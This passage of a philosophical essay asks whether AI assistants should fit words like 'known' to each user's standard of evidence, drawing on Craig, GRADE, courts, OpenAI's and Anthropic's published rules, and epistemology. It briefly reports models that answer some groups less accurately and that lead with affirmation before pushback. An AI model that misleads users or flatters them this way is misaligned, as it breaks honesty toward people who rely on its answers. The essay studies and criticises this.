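However, neither answer mentioned a threshold, so the siblings may well have assumed that the assistant used the same one for both of them. Ines would then have concluded that the assistant's credence was above that threshold, and Daniel that it wasn't. One of them must be wrong, whatever the threshold is. If they both assumed 0.90, Ines has overestimated the assistant's confidence, and if they both assumed 0.75, Daniel has underestimated it.

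An assistant that had adopted their weights would be harder to excuse. In the earlier example, the same anecdote led to a credence of 0.25 with one set of weights and 0.118 with the other. If the assistant gave one figure to Ines and the other to Daniel, each as its own estimate from the same evidence, at least one of them would be wrong about what it thinks. If the assistant instead has no credence apart from the conversation it is in, neither sibling would find out what an independent reader makes of the evidence, which is presumably why they asked.

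Under OpenAI's October rules, the assistant should probably have told Ines and Daniel about the thresholds. A reasonable user would be surprised to learn that the verdict depended on a guess about her, and the verdict mattered because the siblings were about to act on it.

Disclosure removes the deception when the standards are confidence thresholds. Suppose the assistant had told Ines, "This counts as known by the standard I think you use, which is about 80% confidence", and had given Daniel the equivalent answer. Neither would have had to guess what "known" meant, and Ines could have corrected the assistant if it had her standard wrong.

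Even with disclosure, Ines will probably leave out the part about 80% when she tells her father that "the AI says it's known to work", and he may think the verdict is firmer than it is. Disclosure also makes adopting her standard rather pointless, because the assistant could just tell her how confident it is. If it discloses that it has used her weights, as in "if your friend's story counts for as much as you think, the chance is 25%", it is telling her what follows from her standard and no longer giving its own view.

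People who compare assistants' answers or pass them on depend on phrases like "I think" or "it might be" having the same meaning in every conversation. They would depend on the wording much less if assistants stated probabilities, but assistants mostly answer in words. In April 2025, OpenAI told its models to use such phrases and to avoid percentages unless someone explicitly asked for them.

### What the word "known" is for

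The philosopher Edward Craig's account of knowledge explains why a shared meaning is useful. In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), he asked what people need the concept of knowledge for, instead of trying to define it as philosophers usually do. He imagined a simple community whose members need true beliefs about their surroundings but can't gather them all first-hand. For example, someone up a tree can see whether a tiger is coming, but people on the ground can't. The members need a way to pick out who will tell them the truth on a particular question, and Craig hypothesized that we use "knows" to mark people as good informants.

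At first, an inquirer only needs an informant who is reliable enough for their own purposes. But people also recommend informants to each other, and they collect information before they know how they will use it. If you tell your neighbours that someone knows where the safe water is, you can't foresee who will drink it or how much they will lose if the informant is wrong. Craig argues that the concept of knowledge therefore becomes detached from any one inquirer's needs, which he calls "objectivisation". When you say that someone knows, you are then recommending them to anyone, including people with a lot at stake, which would explain why the ordinary standard for knowledge seems high.

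An assistant that fitted "known" to each user would reverse this process. Suppose the assistant in the earlier example gives both Ruth and Omar its verdicts on all 200 answers. Between them they hear 300 "known" verdicts, of which 21 are false and one in three rests on a credence of only 0.85. A stranger who finds one of these verdicts in a forum post, without knowing who asked, has a 7% chance of being misled. If there are nine users like Ruth for every one like Omar, the risk rises to almost 9%, although the evidence is the same. With a fixed threshold of 0.95, it would be 3% whoever had asked.

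That reliability has a drawback for Ruth, who hears "not known" about 100 claims she would have accepted. The assistant can make up for most of this loss by using more than two verdicts. If "very likely" always means a credence between 0.80 and 0.95, Ruth can accept a claim rated "very likely" while Omar looks for more evidence, and neither will misunderstand the other. The earlier objection that a fixed threshold misleads both strict and lenient users applies mainly to an assistant with only two verdicts.

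A single standard also protects people from getting worse answers without realising it. Researchers have found that some models answer less accurately for some groups of users. An assistant that lowered its standard of evidence for anyone who seemed undemanding would add to this problem. Those users would hear more false claims described as known, and they would have no other answer to compare them with.

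Craig's account is a hypothesis about why people have the concept of knowledge, and philosophers have drawn different conclusions from it. David Henderson uses it to defend a form of contextualism, the view that the standard for "know" shifts with context. In his version, the standard depends on the purposes of the community that will rely on the informant. Doctors and historians could then have different standards, but this gives little support to a separate standard for each person who asks.

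### Whose standard it would be

People who want assistants to adapt can object that a fixed standard still comes from somebody, usually a company. OpenAI anticipated this objection in the first Model Spec, published in May 2024. It told the assistant to take an objective point of view by default, but commented that it expected this principle to be the most contentious and challenging to implement, since people disagree about what is objective and true. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI stated that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. It surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and made some changes where they didn't.

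A survey is a sensible way to help choose a threshold, because a threshold depends on how bad people think different mistakes are, but it is a poor way to decide how much weight to give evidence. If most respondents thought that one friend's week of better sleep was strong evidence for a supplement, they would be wrong about how often people sleep better without it.

Medicine and law have both had to set standards for people who disagree, and they did it by publishing the standards, revising them and fitting them to the subject. In medicine, the World Health Organization and many other bodies use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). Reviewers rate their certainty in each finding as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high, and observational studies traditionally start at low. The reviewers then adjust the rating:

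- They can lower it for risk of bias, inconsistent results, evidence that addresses a slightly different question, imprecise estimates or signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished.
- They can raise it if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect.

So a fixed standard can accept evidence other than trials. The provision for very large effects covers cases like the bead in the child's nose.

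Under GRADE, evidence also gets the same rating for every patient, whatever they want. The strength of a recommendation depends on that rating and on benefits, harms, costs and patients' values. Where well-informed patients would make different choices, a panel will usually make a weak recommendation and leave the decision to the patient and doctor. Ruth's feelings about wasted money and bad nights would affect what she should do but not how good the evidence was. The group behind GRADE also revises its rules, and in 2019 it published guidance that lets non-randomised studies start at high certainty when reviewers assess them with a more demanding tool for detecting bias.

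Courts set thresholds by the type of case. In England and the United States, the claimant in an ordinary civil case has to show that the claim is more likely than not, or a credence above 0.5. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Judges generally avoid putting a number on the criminal standard, but the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take this to mean that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the formula *a* / (*a* + *b*) gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 0.91.

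So two courts can reach different verdicts about the same events without contradicting each other. In 1995 a criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murdering Nicole Brown Simpson and Ron Goldman, and in 1997 a civil jury found him liable for the killings. The juries heard partly different evidence, but the different thresholds alone could have led to different verdicts. The verdicts resemble the "unproven" and "known" that Daniel and Ines heard, except that anyone can look up the standard each court applied, and that standard depended on the type of case, not on how demanding Simpson was. Similarly, under OpenAI's April 2025 rules, the assistant should express uncertainty more explicitly when a mistake could do serious harm.

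Assistants' standards are much less public than those in medicine and law. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, invites comments on it and lists the ability to revise it among its criteria for success. But neither the Model Spec nor Claude's constitution says how confident an assistant should be before calling a medical claim known, or how much a case report should count. Under GRADE, reviewers have to give reasons for each rating, so others can challenge them. How much weight an assistant gives a case report depends largely on its training, and even its developer can't look it up. The examples from medicine and law show that a fixed standard can be fair to people who disagree, but developers would have to write down much more than they have so far.

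A single standard also gives everyone the same mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that copies of a model make highly correlated choices, so consistent mistakes compound. But a shared mistake is easier to notice. If an assistant had told a million people in May 2020 that long illness after mild COVID-19 was very unlikely, patients could have quoted the answer and pressed the company to correct it. If it had instead applied each user's own standard, believers and sceptics would both have been satisfied, and the company would have had few complaints to learn from.

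## Keeping one judgement and reporting it against the user's standard

The middle position, which is to keep one judgement and report it against the user's stated standard, has four steps:

1. Form one credence, using the same weights for every user.
2. Find the standard the user has stated, if there is one.
3. Tell the user whether the claim meets that standard.
4. Tell the user what the assistant itself concludes.

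Suppose Ruth writes, "If it worked for someone I know, that's good enough for me. My friend slept better on this supplement, so does it work?" Omar writes, "I only count randomised trials. Does this supplement work?" The assistant has found very little evidence and puts the probability that the supplement works at 0.10, or 0.12 after hearing about Ruth's friend.

The assistant could tell Ruth: "By the test you set, yes, because someone you know took it and slept better. But I don't think it's known to work. People often sleep better after a bad week whatever they take, and I think the chance that it works is about one in ten."

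The assistant could tell Omar, "This isn't established by your standard, because I can't find a randomised trial that shows a benefit. I think there's about a one in ten chance that it works."

If Ruth and Omar compare notes, they will find that the assistant gave them the same estimate and that only their tests differed. The third step depends on what kind of standard the user has stated:

| What the user states | What the assistant checks | What it could say |
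|---|---|---|
| A threshold, such as 95% confidence | Whether its own credence is high enough | "I'm about 85% sure, so this doesn't pass." |
| A kind of evidence, such as randomised trials | Whether such evidence exists and what it shows | "No trial has shown this." |
| A weight, such as a ratio of 3 for a friend's story | What credence would follow from that weight | "By that weight the chance is 25%, but I'd say 12%." |

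This is a fixed standard with an extra sentence about the user's standard. The extra sentence shows Ruth that she and the assistant disagree because they count her friend's story differently. It also lets her correct the assistant if she didn't mean the test so literally. If she hadn't stated a test, the assistant could go straight to its own conclusion.

The first step, keeping one judgement, is hard because a language model processes the whole message before it starts to answer. Ruth's test could therefore influence the assistant's credence as well as how the assistant reports it. If it did, the estimate of "about one in ten" would no longer be the same for everyone.

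### When a framework is clear to both sides

Anthropic's document *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) covers a similar situation. It says that Claude isn't being deceptive when it answers accurately within a framework that is clear from context. If someone asks what a tarot card means, Claude can explain the meaning without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, and the user can still ask what Claude thinks. It calls for more care where an answer could cause harm, as with alternative medicine, but mainly to avoid harm rather than to preserve honesty.

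Tarot is an easy case because believers and sceptics can agree that the Death card traditionally stands for change. But "Does this supplement work?" is a question about what happens in people's bodies, and a herbalist and a trial researcher who disagree about it can't both be right. If the assistant just says "yes", Ruth will assume it is giving its own view. If she had asked "What do herbalists use this for?", the framework would have been clear from the question.

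Some questions fall between these two. Suppose Ruth asks, "How much of this should I take for insomnia?" The assistant could accurately report the usual dose, but she may infer from the answer that the supplement works. A reasonable test is whether she would be surprised to learn that the assistant gives the supplement a one in ten chance of working. If so, the framework wasn't clear to her, even if the assistant had good reason to think it was.

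A framework can also become unclear as a conversation goes on. If Ruth states her test once and then asks about five more remedies, "yes, that one works too" will sound like an ordinary assertion by the last one. The assistant should therefore repeat "by the test you set" whenever it uses her test.

A clear framework may not be enough to keep someone safe. Suppose Ruth asks which herbs traditional practitioners recommend for her child's asthma. She and the assistant both know that the answer describes a tradition, but she could still decide to replace the child's inhaler with them. The assistant should give its own conclusion about the herbs without waiting for her to ask.

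Askell and colleagues also want Claude to consider "implicit standards and preferences", which could be a reason for it to infer a user's standard of evidence from context. Their example is a programmer who probably wants Claude to keep using the same programming language, and Claude can follow that preference without misleading anyone. But if it follows an unstated preference for weak evidence, it may give Ruth a false idea of what it thinks. Askell and colleagues say that being ethical, which includes being honest, should generally take priority over being helpful when the two conflict.

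### Stated and inferred standards in OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's Model Spec distinguishes more sharply between what users say and what an assistant guesses about them. It gives each instruction a level of authority. Users can override "user-level" defaults only explicitly, but they can also override "guidelines" implicitly, such as through context or their history with the assistant. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing.

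By default, the assistant shouldn't mislead the user, but the user can change that default. For example, someone playing a bluffing game can tell the assistant to lie to her. The assistant shouldn't infer from the way she writes that she wants it to.

This suggests that the assistant should treat stated and inferred standards differently. If Ruth tells it to apply her test, it can report the result, and she will know what "yes" means. If it only guesses from an implicit cue that she is easily satisfied, and so tells her that the supplement is known to work, it misleads her. The assistant can still use such guesses to decide how much detail to include or which examples to choose, as long as those choices don't mislead her.

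The distinction matters less for thresholds, because if the assistant guesses Ruth's threshold correctly, its verdict may leave her with the right impression. But Ruth, like Ines and Daniel, could assume the assistant used a different threshold, so it should state the threshold or its credence.

Suppose Ruth writes, "Treat my friends' experiences as proof, and don't tell me what you think." OpenAI's rule lets users explicitly override a default like this, so the assistant could follow both instructions unless a higher-level rule prevented it. Under the middle position, the assistant could leave out its own conclusion, since Ruth would know it was missing, but it would still say "by the test you set". That label matters if she later shows the answer to someone who hasn't seen her instructions.

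The rule has remained through several revisions. In September 2025 OpenAI renamed the highest level and separated it from the level for its own system messages, but the October version has the same distinction between explicit and implicit overrides as the April one. OpenAI's notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 updates don't list any change to the rule.

By October, OpenAI had also committed itself to the rule that customisation and personalisation in its own consumer products, including ChatGPT, should never override any principle above the guideline level. A profile that ChatGPT builds from Ruth's past conversations therefore shouldn't weaken the default against misleading her. It is less clear how the rule applies to custom instructions, which are both a form of customisation and explicit instructions from the user.

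### Arguing from what the listener already accepts

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke used the term "argumentum ad hominem" for pressing someone with the consequences of their own principles or concessions. (Today the term usually means attacking the person who makes an argument.) Locke thought such arguments had limited value, because showing that someone is wrong by their own principles doesn't prove that their opponent is right. To learn about the subject itself, he thought, we need an argument "ad judicium", which uses proofs drawn from the foundations of knowledge or probability.

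An assistant can use Locke's kind of ad hominem argument to test how consistently Ruth applies her standard. Suppose she gives a success story a likelihood ratio of 3 because she thinks 60 in 100 people would sleep better if the supplement worked and 20 in 100 would sleep better if it didn't. Then 40 in 100 would sleep no better if it worked and 80 in 100 would sleep no better if it didn't, so a failure story has a ratio of 40/80, or 0.5. One success story raises a credence of 0.10 to 0.25. If she then hears from two people who slept no better, her credence should fall to about 0.08, below her starting point.

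The assistant could therefore tell Ruth that by her own weights, two failures more than cancel her friend's success. This might persuade her even if a lecture about trials would not. But it doesn't show that 0.08 is the right credence, because her weights may be wrong. The assistant needs to defend its own estimate with evidence that bears directly on the supplement.

For such an argument to be sincere, the assistant must make clear that the weights are Ruth's and that it is only working out what follows from them. Locke didn't state this rule, but it follows from his distinction between ad hominem argument and direct proof. A speaker who passes off the listener's principles as his own is presenting an ad hominem argument as direct proof.

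In "The Idea of Public Reason Revisited" (1997), John Rawls described "reasoning from conjecture", in which people argue from what they believe to be someone else's basic religious or secular doctrines. For example, a secular citizen might try to show a religious neighbour that the neighbour's own faith supports religious toleration. Rawls required the conjecture to be sincere and not manipulative. Speakers must explain openly what they are doing and say that they don't assert the premises themselves.

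Rawls's rule leaves room for inferred standards, because the speaker may guess at the neighbour's beliefs as long as he says he is guessing. The assistant could likewise write, "You seem to go by what has worked for people you know. If that's right, this passes your test, though I use a different one." Saying that this is a guess avoids misleading Ruth and lets her correct the assistant.

But Rawls's speaker uses premises he doesn't share to reach a conclusion he does share, such as toleration. In Ruth's case, the assistant shares neither the premise nor the conclusion. It therefore has to tell her both that it doesn't share her test and that it doubts the supplement works. If it said only that it doesn't share her test, she might assume it had reached the same conclusion for other reasons.

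### Letting users raise the bar but not lower it

Some people favour a one-way rule, under which the assistant would use Omar's stricter standard in its own voice, with no label, but would refuse to do the same with Ruth's looser one. A developer might favour it because nobody can use the setting to get the assistant to endorse a weak claim.

The one-way rule causes trouble when a sceptic applies a strict test to a settled finding. Suppose Omar writes, "Count only randomised trials. Is it known that smoking causes lung cancer?" No trial has randomly assigned people to decades of smoking, so an assistant following the rule would tell him that it is not known. He could then quote the assistant as saying that the question is open.

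In the late 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher, a pioneer of randomised experiments, disputed the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. He suggested that people might inherit both a tendency to smoke and a tendency to get the disease. Jerome Cornfield and several colleagues replied in 1959 that smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers. A hidden trait that explained all of that difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody had found one. Someone who counts only trials as evidence has to ignore this argument, however strong it is.

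The middle position handles the case better. The assistant could tell Omar that the claim that smoking causes lung cancer fails his test because nobody has run such a trial, but that the assistant is more than 99% sure the claim is true. It could also make an argument like Locke's. Doctors adopted insulin for diabetes in the 1920s without randomised trials, so by his test, Omar can't say they knew it worked. If he thinks they did, he isn't applying his test consistently.

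The one-way rule is also hard to define, because a stricter rule about evidence can make a claim easier to accept. Suppose the assistant starts with a credence of 0.90 that a supplement is safe for the liver. It then reads several well-documented reports of liver injury, which together are twenty times as probable if the supplement is harmful as if it is safe. The odds that it is safe fall from 9 to 0.45, so the credence falls to 0.31. If a user applies a stricter rule and tells the assistant to ignore case reports, the credence stays at 0.90, and anyone with a threshold of 0.80 would say the supplement is known to be safe.

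A developer could avoid this by letting users raise the threshold but not lower it or change the weights. The assistant would then never call a claim known on weaker evidence than its default requires. But Omar could still set a threshold of 0.9999 and hear only that hardly anything in medicine is known, unless the assistant also told him its credence.

### Whether readers notice the qualification

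The biggest problem with the middle position is that users may miss half the answer. The assistant's reply to Ruth begins "By the test you set, yes", and she may remember only the "yes".

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examines whether people notice when an assistant corrects a false statement. The researchers first gave seven models false statements in five languages, mostly within requests for something else. For example, a student would mention a false statement and ask for search terms to help with an exam. The models pushed back in 65.3% of their answers to such requests. In 29.4% of the answers, they mixed pushback with affirmation, such as praise for the statement or partial agreement, and usually put the affirmation first.

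The researchers then recruited 300 crowdworkers, 100 each who spoke English, German or Chinese, and randomly assigned them to read one of four kinds of answer:

- explicit refutation, with phrases such as "this is false"
- indirect pushback, such as "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification"
- affirmation followed by indirect pushback
- affirmation only

Each participant read five answers about five false statements and rated each statement's accuracy on a five-point scale before and after reading. Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. After indirect pushback, English speakers rated the false statement as inaccurate 28.7% of the time and German speakers 28.6%. After explicit refutation, the figures were 46.7% and 43.8%, still less than half.

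Unlike the English and German speakers, the Chinese speakers significantly changed their ratings only after answers that affirmed the statement and then pushed back indirectly. They were also more educated on average than the other two groups, and each of the four conditions had only about 25 people per language, so it would be risky to conclude much about Chinese speakers from this. But the difference is a reason not to assume that the English and German results hold everywhere.

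The explicit and indirect conditions also differed in how much pushback the answers contained. Answers in the explicit condition had to contain several refuting phrases, whereas those in the indirect condition had pushback in at most two lines. Some of the difference in results may therefore come from repetition.

Like the third kind of answer, the reply to Ruth puts agreement before doubt, but "I don't think it's known to work" is blunter than most indirect pushback. The closest match would have been affirmation combined with explicit refutation, which the researchers considered testing but left out because the models rarely produced it.

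Ruth would also be reading for a different purpose. The participants thought their job was to pick the three best search terms from each answer. The models' answers to such requests averaged 46.7 lines, only two or three of which contained pushback. Ruth has asked whether the supplement works and gets a three-sentence answer, so she is more likely to notice the doubt. The study is a better guide to cases where an assistant buries its own conclusion in a long answer about something else.

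A defender of the middle position can reply that the assistant should give its own conclusion first. It could tell Ruth, "I don't think this is known to work, and I'd put the chance that it works at about one in ten. It does meet your standard, because your friend slept better on it, but people often sleep better after a bad week whatever they take."

*Pushback in a Haystack* supports stating the conclusion explicitly, but it doesn't test whether stating it first helps. In every condition, the researchers chose answers with the important phrases in the first fifth of the text, so that position wouldn't affect the comparison. Stating the conclusion first still seems an obvious improvement, but the case for it rests mostly on common sense.

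Developers would also have to change how their models write, since most of the models tended to affirm before pushing back. The researchers tried starting the models' answers with "Wait a minute", which made them push back more often and use fewer affirming phrases, but also produced some false positives.

If the conclusion comes first, Ruth will see it even when she reads only one sentence, and so will a friend if she forwards only that sentence. The answer about smoking also needs its conclusion first, because a sceptic would quote the words "not established".

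## Is more than one evidential standard correct?

An assistant can report whether a claim passes Ruth's test or Omar's without judging whether either test is good. But if one of the tests is mistaken, an assistant that adopts it makes the same mistake. Philosophers have argued since the 1870s about whether people can reasonably differ in how much evidence they require. The answer may not be the same for thresholds, weights and the word "know".

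### Seeking truth and avoiding error

The British mathematician W. K. Clifford took the strict view in "The Ethics of Belief", which he presented to the Metaphysical Society in 1876: "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence." Oliveira's *Clifford, William Kingdon* describes this as a moralised version of evidentialism, roughly the view that people should believe only what their evidence supports. Clifford's best-known example is a shipowner who talks himself out of his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants, who drown. Clifford thought the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to be confident on the evidence he had. He also thought that careless belief spreads from person to person like a disease, so it is never a purely private matter.

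The American philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1897), replied that we have two separate aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors. A policy that serves one aim can fail the other, since someone who believes nothing makes no errors but has no true beliefs either. Clifford put avoiding error first. James thought this ranking expressed Clifford's temperament, a horror of being duped, and that nobody else was obliged to share it. He compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound.

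James allowed people to go beyond the evidence only when they face a momentous choice between two live possibilities, can't avoid choosing, and can't settle the question by evidence. His main example was religious faith. In science he recommended waiting for the evidence, and he thought that even in ordinary life people seldom need to act so urgently that a false belief is better than none. His argument doesn't defend Ruth, because researchers could find out whether the supplement works, and she can try it for a month without believing anything about it.

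James also pointed out that faith can sometimes help make itself true, as when someone makes a friend by assuming the other person likes him. Ruth may likewise sleep better because she expects to. But if a placebo would have worked just as well, her belief about the supplement is still false.

Clifford's rule forbids belief on insufficient evidence but doesn't specify how much evidence is sufficient. Ruth could accept the rule and still say that her evidence is sufficient at 0.80.

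### Deriving a threshold from the two aims

The two aims lead to the same kind of formula as the argument from autonomy. Suppose a true belief gains a person R points, a false belief loses them W points, and suspending judgement scores 0. If their credence in a claim is *p*, believing it has an expected score of *p* × R − (1 − *p*) × W. That is above 0 when

*p* > W / (R + W)

With R set at 1, Ruth's threshold of 0.80 corresponds to a W of 4, and Omar's 0.95 to a W of 19.

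Here R and W measure only how much someone cares about being right and about not being wrong. They don't include the practical harms in the argument from autonomy, such as wasted money and bad nights. Even someone who will never take the supplement has to weigh being right against not being wrong.

At a credence of 0.85, Ruth's expected score for believing that the supplement works is 0.85 − (0.15 × 4), or 0.25, so she does better by believing it. Omar's is 0.85 − (0.15 × 19), or −2, so he does better by suspending judgement. They have the same evidence and the same credence, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

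Easwaran (2015), in *Dr. Truthlove*, derives this threshold for an imaginary scholar who loves believing truths and hates believing falsehoods. He assumes that W, the loss from a false belief, is at least as large as R, the gain from a true one. Otherwise she could come out ahead by believing both a claim and its negation, since one of them must be true and would gain her more than the other lost. Under this assumption, the threshold can't fall below 0.5.

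His approach also explains why someone who uses a threshold can sensibly hold beliefs that can't all be true. In a race between six evenly matched horses, each has a 5/6 chance of losing, or about 0.83, so Ruth believes of each horse that it will lose. She is certain to be right about five horses and wrong about one, which scores 5 − 4 = 1, more than the 0 she would get by having no opinion. For Omar, the same six beliefs would score 5 − 19 = −14. He would start to form such beliefs only with 21 horses, when he would be right about 20 and wrong about one, which scores 20 − 19 = 1. Easwaran concludes that a person's beliefs can be inconsistent but still coherent, in the sense that no other set would be sure to score at least as well and might score better.

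Kevin Dorst reaches the same formula in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy* but disagrees with Easwaran about what it describes. Easwaran thinks beliefs are the real mental states and probabilities are a convenient summary of them, while Dorst wants to reduce belief to credence. Readers can use the formula without taking a side.

However, Dorst also argues that one person's threshold changes with the question. In one of his examples, Steve has bought 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery, and 520 other people have one ticket each. Most of us would happily answer "I think Steve will" if asked who will win, although his chance is only 0.48. If a single rival held the other 520 tickets, we would name the rival. Dorst explains that asking "Who do you think will win?" lowers the penalty for a wrong answer. If a true belief is worth 1 and a false one carries a penalty of 2, the threshold is 2/3,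 and nobody's chance of winning is high enough. If the penalty falls to 0.923, the threshold drops just below 0.48 and "Steve" becomes an acceptable answer.

Dorst, however, says he would want more data before believing in a new fundamental particle, even if a study gave it a 0.9 chance of existing. If he is right, 0.80 describes how Ruth treats one question on one occasion. She may want much more before she believes the supplement is safe for her child.

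### Permissivism and uniqueness

Permissivists think that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational response. Schoenfield (2014) defends this view in *Permission to Believe*. Many people would hold different beliefs if they had grown up somewhere else or gone to another school, and learning this can make their beliefs seem arbitrary. Schoenfield argues that this is less worrying if the evidence allowed more than one conclusion.

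The opposing view is the uniqueness thesis, which Roger White defended in "Epistemic Permissiveness" (2005). On this view, a body of evidence allows only one rational attitude to any claim. Some philosophers say "at most one", but *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* uses "exactly one", because "at most one" would also cover dilemmas in which every available attitude is irrational.

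In one argument, White supposes that a juror in a murder trial could conclude from the evidence, equally rationally, that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. She could study the evidence for a week, or she could swallow a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random. If both beliefs would be rational, it is hard to see what the week of study adds, since careful reasoning could have led her to either one. Yet taking the pill would be a bad way to find out whether the defendant is guilty.

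Schoenfield replies that the juror isn't choosing between the conclusions at random, because the juror has her own standards of reasoning, which she thinks are likely to lead her to the truth. By those standards, the pill has an even chance of giving her the wrong belief. Someone with other standards could reason just as carefully and disagree with her. Brueckner and Bundy also conclude that White's arguments fail, after reconstructing them in detail in *On "Epistemic Permissiveness"*.

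Even if White is right about the juror, his argument doesn't count against Ruth and Omar. He was attacking the view that the same evidence can support believing a claim and believing its negation. If two people share a credence and differ only in their thresholds, one can't believe the claim while the other believes its negation, as long as both thresholds are at least 0.5. If their credence in the claim is 0.85, their credence in its negation is 0.15, which is too low for either of them to believe it. At most, Ruth believes the claim and Omar suspends judgment.

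The best argument for permissivism, at least about outright belief, comes from James's two aims. Thomas Kelly, a philosopher who takes this argument seriously without fully endorsing it, says that if he learned that someone weighed the aims differently from him, he wouldn't think their response to the evidence unreasonable. He might even think any other response would be unreasonable for them. A defender of uniqueness who insists that Ruth and Omar can't both be right would have to show that only one ratio of W to R is correct, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would establish that.

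Practical concerns may matter too. Quanbeck and Worsnip's *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment* (2025) discusses a recovering alcoholic who comes home from a talk smelling of wine because the speaker spilled some on his sleeve. His wife has fairly good evidence that he has started drinking again, but it would hurt him if she wrongly believed it. Some philosophers say that the risk of hurting him raises how much evidence she needs to justify her belief. Quanbeck and Worsnip think that the evidence can permit more than one attitude, and that practical reasons can then favour one of them. On their view, Ruth's reasons for wanting an answer could affect whether she believes the claim without changing how good her evidence is.

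### Why the argument doesn't extend to weights

Horowitz's *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"* explains why James's two aims don't also justify Ruth's high opinion of her friend's story. It starts with two people in a diner. One prefers salty food and should order the fries, and the other prefers sweet food and should order the ice cream. Kelly suggests that credences might work the same way, so that two people with the same evidence about an election could reasonably have credences of 0.7 and 0.6 that the Democrat will win, because one cares more about believing the truth and the other about avoiding error.

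To test this idea, we need a way to score credences. A common method is to penalise a credence by the square of its distance from the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose Omar thinks a claim has a 0.85 chance of being true. If he adopts a credence of *x*, his expected penalty is

0.85 × (1 − *x*)² + 0.15 × *x*²

which is smallest when *x* is 0.85. He can't expect to do better by being more cautious. There are many other scoring rules, and some punish overconfidence more severely than others. But they all have this feature if they are "strictly proper", which means that a person always gets the best expected score from the credence they already have. People who weigh the two aims differently might choose different rules from this family, and every rule would tell Omar to stay at 0.85.

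Rules without this feature have strange results. Suppose the penalty is the distance from the truth, not its square. Someone with a credence of 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.42 if she keeps it and only 0.30 if she moves to 1. She would therefore do best, by her own estimate, to become certain, although she has learned nothing new. Horowitz also considers a person who works out what the evidence supports and then raises or lowers the result to suit her taste for risk. Horowitz objects that this seems to go beyond the evidence, when the permissivist was supposed to be describing what the evidence supports.

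The likelihood ratio for Ruth's story also depends on a fact about the world, how often people recover when a remedy is useless, and her feelings about error don't change that fact. Suppose researchers follow 1,000 people who sleep badly and take nothing, and 400 of them sleep better the next week. Then a report that one randomly chosen user slept better can't have a likelihood ratio above 2.5, because even with a perfect remedy at most 100% of users could improve, and 100/40 is 2.5. Ruth's ratio of 3 would require 120% of users to improve. If she doesn't know about the 400, her ratio might be a reasonable guess. But once she finds out, she can't justify keeping it by saying that her standards are different.

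Permissivists can reply that evidence produces a credence only in combination with a prior, the credence someone had before the evidence came in, and that rational people may have different priors. Horowitz accepts that if both credences in the election example are rational, they must differ because the priors differ. Priors could affect Ruth's conclusion in two ways.

One way people can differ is in their starting credence in a claim. Suppose Ruth begins with a credence of 0.40 that a supplement works and Omar begins with 0.10. Weak evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, raises her credence to 0.50 and his to 0.14, leaving them slightly further apart. Evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises both above 0.99, so their starting credences hardly matter.

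Prior beliefs can also affect the likelihood ratio, because "the supplement works" is vague. It might work slightly, so that 45 in 100 users sleep better, or well, so that 80 in 100 do. If 40 in 100 sleep better without it, the ratio for one success is 1.125 in the first case and 2 in the second. Someone who thinks the two cases are equally likely if the supplement works should use a ratio of about 1.56. Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that any effect is slight should use about 1.21. These two people can agree on every measured frequency and still give the same success story different weights.

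This reply is correct, but it doesn't establish all that Ruth needs. No mixture of the two cases produces a ratio above 2. Priors about herbal remedies must also fit the evidence, such as how many similar remedies have done well in trials. When people agree on the ratios, enough evidence brings their credences together even if some started with unusual priors, but the error from a mistaken ratio compounds with each new story.

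Permissivists also face a puzzle about why being rational is valuable. *How permissive is rationality?* (2021) examines Horowitz's version, which targets those who think that evidence allows a range of credences, but not just any credence. Suppose the evidence allows anything from 0.2 to 0.7, and Ruth's credence is 0.7. A credence of 0.2 would then be rational, while 0.71 would be irrational. But from Ruth's perspective, 0.71 is likely to be much more accurate than 0.2, so she has no obvious reason to prefer the rational credence. Dogramaci, Horowitz and Schoenfield were still debating whether permissivism is true in *Are You Now or Have You Ever Been an Impermissivist?* (2024).

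### Whether "know" has a fixed meaning

So far the question has been what Ruth and Omar may believe. They also use the word "know", and some philosophers think its meaning depends on who is speaking and why.

Contextualists compare "know" to "tall". A boy can count as tall when we are talking about his class at school but not when we are talking about basketball players, although his height hasn't changed. Similarly, they say, the sentence "she knows that the bank is open" can be true in one conversation and false in another, even if she has the same evidence. Stewart Cohen, Keith DeRose and David Lewis developed the best-known versions of contextualism in the 1980s and 1990s.

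DeRose's main example is about a couple who drive past their bank on a Friday afternoon and see long queues. The husband suggests coming back on Saturday and says he knows the bank will be open because he was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In a second version, they have written a large cheque that will bounce unless they pay money in before Monday. His wife points out that banks sometimes change their hours and asks whether he really knows. He admits he doesn't and goes in to check. DeRose thinks what the husband says is true in both versions. The husband has the same evidence each time, but a claim to know has to meet a higher standard in the second conversation.

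In "Elusive Knowledge" (1996), Lewis explained the shift by proposing that someone knows a claim when their evidence rules out every possibility in which it is false, except those the speakers are properly ignoring. One of his rules is that speakers can't properly ignore a possibility they are paying attention to. So the wife can make it false to say that her husband "knows" just by mentioning that banks change their hours.

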